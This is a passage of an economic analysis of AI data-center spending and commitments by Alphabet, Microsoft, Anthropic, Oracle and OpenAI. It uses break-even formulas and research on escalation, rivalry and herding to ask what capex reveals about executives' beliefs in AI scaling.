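### Obligations that capex leaves out

According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun at the end of September, in addition to its $924 billion of purchase commitments. Together they total more than five times its expected capex for 2026. The purchase commitments cover inventory and energy as well as data centers, and Alphabet has begun selling systems built on its own AI chips, so some of what it buys will go to customers. Its quarterly figures do not show how much of the total it could cancel.

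Companies can also promise to cover someone else's loss. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Alphabet's 2025 accounts lists guarantees of up to $5.7 billion for companies buying equipment with long delivery times so that they can later supply Alphabet with power. Alphabet pays only if something goes wrong, so this support would not appear in its capex even though it helps get power projects built.

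Leases can grow well before capex does. Microsoft's annual reports show that its leases not yet begun, mostly for data centers, rose from about $42 billion in June 2023 to about $117 billion in June 2024. Its capex was $41 billion in 2023 and reached $118 billion in 2025. Someone watching only capex would have noticed Microsoft's change of plan a year or more late. The lease and capex figures are not directly comparable, because the leases can run for up to 20 years.

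Anthropic is an extreme case. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Under American accounting rules, a lease appears only in the notes to the tenant's accounts until the tenant can start using the asset, when it is added to the balance sheet.

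In off-balance-sheet financing, a separate company borrows money to buy an asset and rents it to the company that needs it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned deal of this kind in June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. None of that money would count as Anthropic's capex, although Anthropic's orders were the reason for borrowing it.

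### Who loses if demand fails

When a hyperscaler builds with its own money, its shareholders bear the first losses if the investment fails. Its lenders lose only if the whole company gets into financial trouble, which is unlikely at Alphabet or Amazon.

The losses would spread further if Anthropic could not pay. Its shareholders would lose first, and they may soon include many more members of the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56-63 billion. Cloud providers and landlords would then have unpaid bills and empty capacity. The businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue would lose very little, because they pay for what they use and, Kahn reports, many can leave with little or no notice.

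A strict contract may not fully protect a supplier if the buyer can't pay. A subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German solar manufacturer, had promised to pay Hemlock Semiconductor for silicon whether or not it took delivery, and then the price of silicon collapsed. In 2016 an American court ordered the subsidiary to pay about $793 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

The planned chip deal divides the risk more finely. Investors would buy about $31 billion of senior notes, which get paid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before any debt was repaid, and the chips sold for $18 billion. The junior investors would lose everything, and the senior investors would be $13 billion short. Broadcom had reportedly agreed to support the value of the chips for the senior investors, so it would cover some of that shortfall. Broadcom also finances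 Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest, which Anthropic does not have to pay in cash as it accrues (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom could therefore lose money on both the chips and its loans to Anthropic.

Meta has 20% stakes in the Louisiana and Texas projects and must invest about $8.2 billion of their $41 billion cost, while its partners and their lenders provide the rest. But Meta could bear more than 20% of a loss. When it announced the Louisiana venture in 2025, it took an initial lease of only four years but guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, it must pay the venture, up to a fixed limit.

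### How sharing the loss lowers the threshold

In the earlier break-even example, with cost I = 100, value V = 300 and recoverable share s = 0.4, building paid if the probability of demand, p, was above 23%. Now suppose the builder bears only a share k of the loss but still keeps the whole gain. The threshold becomes

p > k(1 − s)I / (V − I + k(1 − s)I).

The full loss is 60 and the gain is 200. A builder that bears half of the loss needs the probability of demand, p, to be above 30/230, or 13%, and one that bears a quarter needs it to be above 15/215, or 7%. A 7% threshold is so low that the decision to build is almost no evidence of whether the builder expects demand.

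Sharing the loss has this effect only if the builder keeps most of the gain. A partner who took three quarters of both the loss and the profit would leave the threshold at 23%. Meta's projects are closer to the formula because its partners mainly receive rent, so most of the extra profit would go to Meta if AI earned far more than expected.

Lenders also charge for the risk they take. Suppose a lender covers 45 of the possible loss of 60 and wants an extra payment if demand arrives, just large enough to break even on average. A lender that put p at 80% would ask for about 11, and the builder's threshold would stay near 7%. A lender that put p at 23% would ask for 150, which would leave the builder a gain of only 50 and raise its threshold back to 23%.

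An optimistic lender can let a company build even if the company has doubts about scaling. Suppliers may also accept the risk of loss for little compensation because they profit from selling the chips.

### Why a new commitment reveals more than a half-built site

Economists call a cost sunk once nobody can recover it. A company should be more careful about taking on such costs, particularly if it could learn more by waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under plausible assumptions a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

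In the same example, suppose the company bears the whole loss and could wait a year to find out whether demand has arrived, but starting late would reduce its profit from 200 to 180. The expected profit is 260p − 60 from building now and 180p from waiting. Building now is better only if p is above 75%, compared with 23% for a company that must build now or never. If starting late would halve the profit, the threshold is 38%.

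An irreversible commitment can therefore be strong evidence of confidence when the company could have waited without much harm. A contract that is cheap to exit is weaker evidence, because the company can sign it and still wait to see what happens.

Once the company has started building, the value of p needed to justify finishing falls as it spends more. Suppose it has spent 50 of the 100 and could recover 20 by stopping. Finishing costs another 50 and is worthwhile if p is above 12%. With 90 already spent, the threshold is about 2%.

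Suppose the executives put p at 40% when they began building a site, then lowered it to 15% after a disappointing model. They should finish the half-built site but not start another. Their capex could stay high for a year or two, and an outsider would see no sign that they had changed their minds.

People may also continue with projects they ought to abandon, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students gave it an average of about $13.1 million if they had picked it themselves and about $9.4 million if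 the previous executive had.

Students in an exercise have no money at stake, so later researchers looked at real organizations. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after allowing for how well they played. Camerer and Weber (1999) reexamined the data and found a weaker effect.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies corporate acquisitions, which are closer to capital spending. When a company pays for an acquisition with a fixed number of its own shares, a rise in the stock market before the deal closes makes the purchase more expensive for reasons unrelated to the business it is buying. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these chance price changes were 8-9% less likely to sell the business later than buyers at the 25th percentile, and the effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive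 who had made the deal was still in charge. The effect is modest and much smaller than in Staw's experiment, but it suggests that continued spending under the same executives is weaker evidence of what insiders believe than the same spending under new ones.

Capex partly reflects old decisions, so new commitments are a better guide to current beliefs. Outsiders can estimate them by adding what a company paid or canceled during a period to the change in its outstanding commitments. If a company pays $20 billion of its commitments and the total stays at $900 billion, it has signed about $20 billion of new ones.

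Anthropic's leases that had not yet begun grew from about $321.4 billion at the end of June to $451.2 billion at the end of September. Over the same three months, its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, AdValorem reports. Adding about $130 billion of leases during a slowdown is better evidence of confidence than paying for computing power it had ordered long before. But Anthropic had probably begun negotiating many of these leases before growth slowed, so the leases it signs over the next few quarters will show more clearly whether the slowdown changed its expectations.

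## OpenAI's Stargate and its computing commitments

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower figure, about $600 billion by 2030. The two totals cover different periods and probably different obligations, so the lower figure is not necessarily a retreat.

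### What Stargate had in January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 21, 2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centers for OpenAI. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and the Abu Dhabi state fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners said they would begin spending $100 billion immediately, although they were still finalizing agreements.

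Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab, wrote within hours that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured "well under $10B", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). Altman denied it and invited Musk to visit the first site.

Others shared Musk's doubts. Tangermann's *There's Apparently a Huge Financial Problem With Trump's Massive AI Project* quotes a source who told the Financial Times that the partners had not worked out the financing. It also cites a report that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion for a 40% stake. At that price, Stargate's total equity would have been $47.5 billion, less than a tenth of the headline figure. Lenders and later investors would have had to supply the rest.

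But Altman was right that construction had begun. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, judged that SoftBank was nowhere near having the money but that builders were already at work in Abilene, Texas. Data Center Dynamics said the site was probably an existing Oracle project. Abilene was good evidence that OpenAI wanted more computing power, but work there had started before the announcement. The other $400 billion was an ambition that the partners could state without giving up much.

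### How the total reached $1.4 trillion

OpenAI then made agreements with seven main suppliers during 2025. The table gives the sizes that the companies announced or the press reported.

| Supplier | Size | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years | Cloud capacity |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Cloud services |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Cloud capacity |
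| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Cloud capacity |
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent, with up to $100 billion of investment in OpenAI |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Chips, with rights to buy AMD shares cheaply |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Chips that OpenAI helps design |

The four cloud agreements total about $610 billion, or 44% of $1.4 trillion. The chip makers' agreements specify computing capacity but not a fixed price, and at least one was only preliminary. More than two months after Nvidia announced its deal, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." The chip and cloud agreements may overlap, because cloud companies fill their data centers with chips from the same makers.

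Altman said in a post on October 29 that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts, at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion, or $47 billion per gigawatt. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, he was comfortable with this because he expected growth in "model capability" and in revenue. Executives rarely connect their spending so directly to the claim that models will improve. But this was only a statement, and Altman needed investors to share his optimism.

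His ambitions went much further than 30 gigawatts. The Information reported an internal target of about 250 gigawatts within eight years, which would have cost some $12.5 trillion at the prices of the time. OpenAI expected to have about 2.4 gigawatts of Nvidia-powered capacity by the end of 2025, ten times as much as at the start of 2024. Its stated commitments were still over 12 times that expected capacity, and the internal target was about 100 times.

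In a podcast that autumn, the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in commitments. "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," Altman replied, according to Futurism. He gave a fuller answer in a post on November 6. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as calling the risk of too little computing power "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much".

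In the newsvendor rule described earlier, "more significant" refers to the cost of a shortage and "more likely" refers to demand. Either claim would justify a larger order, so outsiders cannot tell from the order's size how confident Altman was about demand.

He also wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers and that "we should fail" if it made mistakes it could not fix, as Bajwa reported for Reuters. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office released a letter asking when the company would seek public money (*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). The answer affects how to interpret OpenAI's commitments, because a company that expects a rescue has less to lose by overbuilding.

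### Whether $600 billion was a cut

Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported the February figures from a person familiar with them. The $600 billion total stops in 2030, while Altman had described the $1.4 trillion total as covering eight years, or until about 2033. The difference would be a 57% cut only if both totals covered the same thing.

How much of the original $1.4 trillion OpenAI planned to spend in the first five years depends on how fast it meant to increase its spending. The table shows three schedules that each total $1.4 trillion over eight years.

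| Yearly spending | Total for the first five years | What $600 billion would mean |
|---|---|---|
| $175 billion every year | $875 billion | A cut of 31% |
| $76 billion at first, growing 23% a year | $600 billion | No change |
| $30 billion at first, growing nearly 50% a year | About $385 billion | An increase of more than half |

The first schedule is the least realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $16 billion on computing power in 2025, so it could hardly have planned to spend $175 billion the next year. The difference in years could therefore explain the whole gap between the totals.

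The totals may also count different obligations, as Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Has $1.4T in Data Center Commitments, and a Separate $600B Target* points out. Altman's total was the full cost of owning 30 gigawatts, whoever paid at first, while the later total was OpenAI's planned spending on computing power.

OpenAI's signed cloud contracts have grown by $120 billion since 2025. In November 2026 AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of them at face value, including Oracle's $300 billion and Microsoft's $250 billion, both unchanged. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from Amazon's total for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, up from $38 billion. A contract with the chip maker Cerebras accounts for the rest of the increase.

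If the February plan still holds, at least $130 billion of these contracts must fall due after 2030 or never turn into spending. If OpenAI scaled back its plans, it probably did so in the looser agreements with chip makers, which were the cheapest to change.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 rose from about $200 billion in documents it showed investors in 2025 to more than $280 billion. A company losing faith in AI would be unlikely to raise its forecast by 40%, unless it was trying to impress the investors it was asking for over $100 billion. OpenAI may have chosen its spending totals for the same reason, giving a huge figure when it wanted to look like the industry's largest builder and a smaller one once investors began to worry about overspending.

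### Fast growth and missed targets

The next table compares OpenAI's commitments with its revenue. The last column divides by yearly revenue, multiplying the quarterly figure by four.

| Date | Commitments or plans | Revenue | Multiple of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | About $6 billion, annualized | 83 |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion over eight years | $13.1 billion in 2025 | 107 |
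| February 2026 | $600 billion by 2030 | Just over $20 billion, annualized | 30 |
| September 2026 | $750 billion | $10 billion in the quarter | 19 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion in cloud contracts | About $50 billion, annualized | 15 |

The definitions change from row to row, so the multiples are only a rough guide. The commitments have grown since February, so most of the fall in the multiples comes from higher revenue.

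Even so, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) adds that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly warned colleagues that OpenAI might have trouble funding future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous".

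If Friar did give the warning, it is better evidence of what insiders thought than anything OpenAI told investors, because a finance chief has little reason to exaggerate problems to colleagues. But the warning was about money and was not a sign that Friar doubted the models.

Another apparent disappointment was mostly due to accounting. Reporters put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September, but in October it turned out to be $50 billion. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. AI companies' share prices still fell on the news, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report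 that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that fourth-quarter revenue was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections.

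AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

These misses do not mean that OpenAI has fallen behind the growth it needs in the long run. To rise from $13.1 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030, its revenue would have to grow about 85% a year. At that steady rate, it would reach $24 billion in 2026. OpenAI took in about $17 billion in the second and third quarters alone, and would add over $12 billion in the fourth if sales stayed flat.

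Even with steady growth, though, OpenAI's revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total about $580 billion, slightly less than the $600 billion planned for computing power alone. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites internal projections that OpenAI would spend about $278 billion more cash than it brought in over those five years. The shortfall projected in the 2025 documents was reportedly $115 billion through 2029.

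OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but that would cover little more than two average years of the projected shortfall. It has since postponed its stock market listing to 2027. EconoTimes reports that it now wants to raise at most $20 billion in the meantime, less than it sought in September.

### What OpenAI built and signed after February

Abilene is the clearest case of a plan that became a working data center. Oracle said in November 2026 that the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had used it to train a model Oracle calls Astra-6. Oracle's next large Texas campus, in Shackelford County, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's newest chips there within weeks.

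In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a much larger campus in Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 0.8 gigawatts should start running in 2028 and that construction will continue through 2032.

A lease of this size suggests that OpenAI had not given up on expansion in February. But Nvidia is financially supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI leaves and nobody else wants the site. SB Energy could therefore build even if it had little confidence in OpenAI. The guarantee suggests that OpenAI's commitment alone was not enough to get the project financed.

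OpenAI kept signing computing deals while its revenue was flat. On November 16 the cloud company TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). OpenAI's managers would have known by then that sales had stalled. But the deal is small, at about 1.5% of the 30 gigawatts Altman had described, and the two companies had probably been negotiating for some time.

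Some of OpenAI's other commitments that month were promises to communities near its data centers rather than purchases, including a promise to pay in full for electricity and grid upgrades. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that OpenAI also promised financial assurances to protect other electricity users if it delays or cancels a project. That would make canceling more expensive, so future OpenAI projects could be slightly better evidence of its intentions than earlier ones.

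### Oracle's bet on OpenAI

Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue. Oracle has to build most of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it, and unlike Microsoft or Amazon, it started with a small cloud business and little spare cash.

On November 20, 2026, Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed for its OpenAI infrastructure contract, and that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Earlier that month it had sold about $9.9 billion in shares and another $10 billion in notes. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that these sales used up the $20 billion limit Oracle had set on new money from financial markets through fiscal 2030, not counting refinanced debt.

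That $20 billion is less than Oracle spent on capex from June to August. So the "fully funded" claim depends heavily on Oracle's own operations, credit from suppliers, and customers who pay in advance or bring their own hardware. If OpenAI is one of those customers, some of Oracle's funding depends on OpenAI's ability to raise money.

Oracle's specific claim that it has secured the money is better evidence than its forecast of more than $30 billion in free cash flow in fiscal 2029.

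Oracle's notes will pay investors 7.0% to 8.65% interest a year. Part of that reflects general interest rates, but lenders who considered the contract safe would probably have accepted less. Oracle's willingness to build is strong evidence that its executives expect OpenAI to pay. They could believe that without expecting rapid AI progress, if they thought OpenAI could keep attracting customers or investors.

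### Conviction or dependence on outside money

One reading is that only firm believers would sign contracts like these. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, OpenAI would bring in only about $200 billion by the end of 2030, which would not cover its payments. It needs rapid growth to honor the contracts, and the slowdown after GPT-6.2 suggests that growth depends on having better models than competitors. For OpenAI, the claim that demand will grow is therefore hard to separate from the claim that models will improve, whereas a hyperscaler can rent its data centers to whichever lab is ahead.

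People with access to OpenAI's plans had some reason to share this confidence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen (Fortune, 2025), though he was not a neutral judge because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI.

The commitments may instead reflect OpenAI's need for outside capital. Large announcements can persuade investors that OpenAI will be among the winners, and persuade suppliers to reserve scarce chips for it. The commitments may also cost OpenAI's owners less than the totals suggest. If demand collapses and a company has assets worth $50 billion, its owners lose the same amount whether it promised creditors $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the creditors can take only those assets.

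The extra commitments matter if demand grows but falls short of the company's hopes, the risk that made Amodei buy cautiously. A lab that signs anyway must either think this unlikely or expect its suppliers to accept less than it promised to pay. Oracle, for example, might well prefer a reduced payment to leaving a data center's chips idle.

AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, while Anthropic's filings describe most of its contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI's contracts may be just as strict, but they are weaker public evidence of what insiders believe about scaling because outsiders cannot see the cancellation terms.

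The unfunded $500 billion, the unsigned Nvidia deal, and OpenAI's change to its headline total while it was raising money fit the second reading better. Construction at Abilene and the larger Amazon contract fit the first, because they required suppliers to commit resources and OpenAI to take on more obligations. Altman may also sincerely believe in scaling and know that large numbers are useful, and nothing OpenAI has signed rules that out.

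If OpenAI eventually cancels contracts, the reason will also be ambiguous. Friar's reported warning was about paying for computing power, so a cancellation might show only that investors had stopped lending or buying shares, even though the people who had seen the next model still wanted all the computing power OpenAI had ordered.

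## Rivalry, fear of underinvesting and imitation

The heads of Alphabet and Meta defended their capital spending by arguing that too little computing power was a bigger danger than too much, and Altman later made the same argument. An executive can believe this without being sure that AI will keep improving.

### What Pichai and Zuckerberg said

In July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the hyperscalers might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He added that if Alphabet did build too much, it could use the infrastructure across its other products for years.

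Sandler also asked whether AI training was close to hitting "some kind of wall" because developers were running out of new data. Without ruling this out, Pichai said that a few efforts would apply more computing power and push the limits of the models, and that "regardless of how that plays out" other improvements would keep making them more capable. His case for capex therefore didn't depend on scaling continuing to work.

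Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in a September 2025 podcast interview. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). His example of that risk was a company that built as though superintelligence were five years away when it was possible in three.

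Suppose Meta would waste $200 billion if it built for the earlier date and superintelligence came late, and would lose $1 trillion if it built for the later date and superintelligence came early. Meta should then build for the earlier date if it sees more than a 17% chance of early superintelligence (200/1,200). If being late would cost only $200 billion, that threshold rises to 50%. Zuckerberg put no figure on the cost of being late, so his remark is very weak evidence of how soon he expected superintelligence.

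In the same interview, he called an AI bubble "quite possible", according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said companies that built railroads and fiber-optic networks had borrowed too much, and many failed when demand was slow to arrive. He thought AI might avoid this if models and demand both kept growing.

These remarks are more believable than most of what executives say about spending because they include an admission that the money may be wasted. Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had said at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to President Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief later said that the figure included business operations as well as data centers.

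### How a rival lowers the threshold

In the earlier break-even example, building a data center paid if the probability of demand, p, was above 60/260, or 23%. That assumed a company could stay out at no cost. Now suppose that if demand arrives and a rival has built, a company that stayed out loses L = 200 from its existing business. Building is better than staying out when

pV + (1 − p)sI − I > −pL,

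which means when

p > (1 − s)I / (V − sI + L) = 60/460, or about 13%.

At p = 15%, the company expects to lose 21 if it builds the data center and 30 if it stays out, so it should build. Rivalry therefore weakens the return claim as well as the improvement claim, because a company may spend heavily on a project it expects to lose money on.

Pichai justified spending by saying that underinvesting would be costly, which means a high L, and that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure, which means a high recoverable share, s. Both reasons lower the threshold.

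| Loss from staying out if demand arrives (L) | 40% recoverable (s = 0.4) | 80% recoverable (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 9% |
| 200 | 13% | 5% |
| 500 | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2% |

The bottom right cell shows a company that is almost certain demand will not arrive but still spends as if it will. Outsiders cannot measure L, and executives have some reason to exaggerate it, since fear of falling behind is a convenient excuse for having spent too much.

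### Building early to get there first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied how competing companies decide when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper over time. Suppose a market has room for one large data center, worth 110 to whoever builds first and nothing to anyone else. Building costs 100 this year, 80 next year and 65 the year after. A company without rivals would wait two years and make 45.

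If a company has a rival, waiting two years is a mistake, because the rival can build after one year and make 30. Waiting even one year is a mistake, because the rival can build now and make 10. Racing to build first eliminates most of the profit, although nobody's estimate of the market has changed from 110. An outsider who saw a company build at the least profitable moment might wrongly conclude that it expected a far bigger market.

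David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He imagined someone who controlled the only AI company in the world and was certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet, and asked how fast they would build. He concluded that they would take their time. They would wait for some revenue, see how well liquid cooling worked, and build power plants in the right places first.

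Companies without rivals would also have a reason to wait, and it would be stronger the more they believed in AI. If models and chips improve quickly, a data center designed today may soon be out of date. A company that believes in AI but has no rivals could therefore spend less this year than a skeptical company with several rivals.

In Cahn's account, Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot wait, because each risks losing cloud customers to the others. When one raises its spending, the others have a reason to follow, and all three can afford it. Land, power and labor are also in short supply, so a company that doesn't secure them now may find that a competitor has taken them. Overbuilding can even be a rational defense if only companies that can absorb large write-offs will survive in the market. Cahn offered no direct evidence of what executives were thinking, and his firm, Sequoia, backs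 startups that benefit from cheap computing power.

Andy Jassy has since described Amazon's position in much the same way. Fitzgerald quotes him telling analysts in October 2026 that it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in".

Races can also lead companies to spend more on research in total than is worthwhile for society, partly because they duplicate one another's work (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980). Each company counts the whole prize as a gain, even if winning only means making a discovery slightly before someone else would have.

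Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath, who writes Sources, in an interview that he wanted "significantly higher compute per researcher than any other lab". A company with that goal has to buy more chips whenever a competitor does, even if it has learned nothing new about scaling. He also said he had started a new lab because Meta was not on course to reach the frontier. Some of Meta's extra spending was therefore a response to falling behind. An outsider looking only at capex could mistake it for growing confidence in scaling.

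If racing explains much of the spending, companies should compete hardest for things a rival could take from them, such as power connections. They should also slow down if an important rival drops out.

### Copying other companies

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how sensible people can ignore their own information and copy one another. Suppose five companies decide in turn whether to build, and each will build if it thinks the chance of success is at least 50%. Each starts with an estimate of 50% and has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time.

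The first company gets a good result, puts the chance of success at 70% and builds. If the second company's test is bad, the two results cancel out and it puts the chance at 50%, which is still enough for it to build. It would also have built after a good result, so others can't infer its test result from its decision. The third company is then in the same position as the second, and so are the fourth and fifth.

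All five companies build, but their spending reflects only one company's information, so an outsider should put the chance of success at 70%. An outsider who assumed that all five had seen good results would put it at nearly 99%.

Companies copy each other in this way only when their own information is fairly weak. If the second company had a test that was right 90% of the time, a bad result would lower its estimate to about 21% even after it had seen the first company build, and it would not build. Alphabet and Meta can test their own unreleased models, so they are less likely than Oracle to rely on what others do. But a reliable test of a model does not show whether customers will pay for it, and even Alphabet may learn a good deal about that from watching its competitors.

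Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. Good managers tend to reach similar conclusions because they all see some of the truth, while bad managers make unrelated mistakes. A manager who does the opposite of everyone else therefore looks like a bad one. If the whole industry builds data centers and demand falls short, shareholders may blame bad luck, so a finance chief with private doubts may find it safer to approve the spending.

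Spending driven by imitation can also reverse quickly. In the example, all five companies are relying on a single result, so convincing bad news made public could lead them all to stop at once. Five companies that each had strong evidence of their own would be less likely to stop together.

### Overlooking what competitors are building

Companies can also overbuild without copying anyone, if each overlooks that the others are responding to the same shortage. Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied ships that carry cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. When shipping rates were high, owners ordered many new ships and paid high prices for existing ones, and their later returns were poor. Greenwood and Hanson argued that owners expected high demand to last too long and partly overlooked how many ships their competitors were ordering. In the paper's model, even modest mistakes like these caused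 large swings in prices and investment.

Data centers also take years to build, so those that companies order during a shortage may open at about the same time. Suppose a new data center costs 20 a year to own and earns 35 minus the number that the industry builds. The industry breaks even if it builds 15. Each of five companies expects the other four to build 11 in total, so it builds the remaining 4. Together they build 20, each data center earns 5 less than it costs, and all five companies lose money.

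Every company in this example forecasts demand correctly and expects to break even. But taking the 20 data centers as the industry's estimate of profitable demand would overstate that estimate by a third, because each company thought the limit was 15. For the same reason, adding up hyperscalers' capex, as Wachter and Wachter did, could exaggerate what the companies believe.

If this explanation is right, rental prices will fall once the new capacity opens. They were still rising in the first half of 2026, so the industry had not overbuilt by then. AI companies may also make this mistake less often than shipowners did, because several of them publish capex guidance every quarter. But Alphabet still cannot easily tell how much of Amazon's new capacity will compete for the same customers.

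### Confidence that depends on other people's confidence

Optimism is sometimes justified only if enough people share it. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, February 2026) models an economy that can settle in either of two states, one with little capital and no AI, and the other with a great deal of both.

Two features of AI make the second state possible. AI can do workers' tasks, so adding more of it reduces the return on capital more slowly than adding ordinary machines would. AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes it cheaper to keep a large stock of capital.

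To get there, companies have to build quickly, and in the model they do so only when investors value capital highly. Capital grows at the rate

ψ ln q − δ,

where q is the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace, δ is depreciation, and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to q. If δ is 10% a year and ψ is 0.5, capital stays constant at q = 1.22 and grows by about 10% a year at q = 1.5.

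If investors become optimistic together, q jumps, companies build, and the larger stock of capital eventually justifies the optimism. If they lose confidence partway, q falls and companies stop building, which proves the pessimists right. Because the technology is the same in both cases, capital spending could surge or collapse without any insider learning anything new about AI models.

Caballero changed this mechanism in June. In the revised paper, *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), investors with accurate expectations never pay enough to move the economy out of the low-capital state. It takes a period of overvaluation, when investors think capital earns an extra return, x, that does not exist. As evidence accumulates, this belief fades:

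x(t) = x(0) / (1 + ht),

where h is how quickly they learn at first. Suppose they start out expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year. If h is 0.5, they still expect 3 points after two years and 1.5 after six. If h is 0.1, they still expect almost 4 points after six years.

The boom succeeds only if the mistaken belief lasts until companies have installed enough capital for the high-capital state to sustain itself. Mild optimism that lasts can therefore achieve more than strong optimism that investors soon give up. Even if the boom succeeds, investors were wrong about their returns when they invested.

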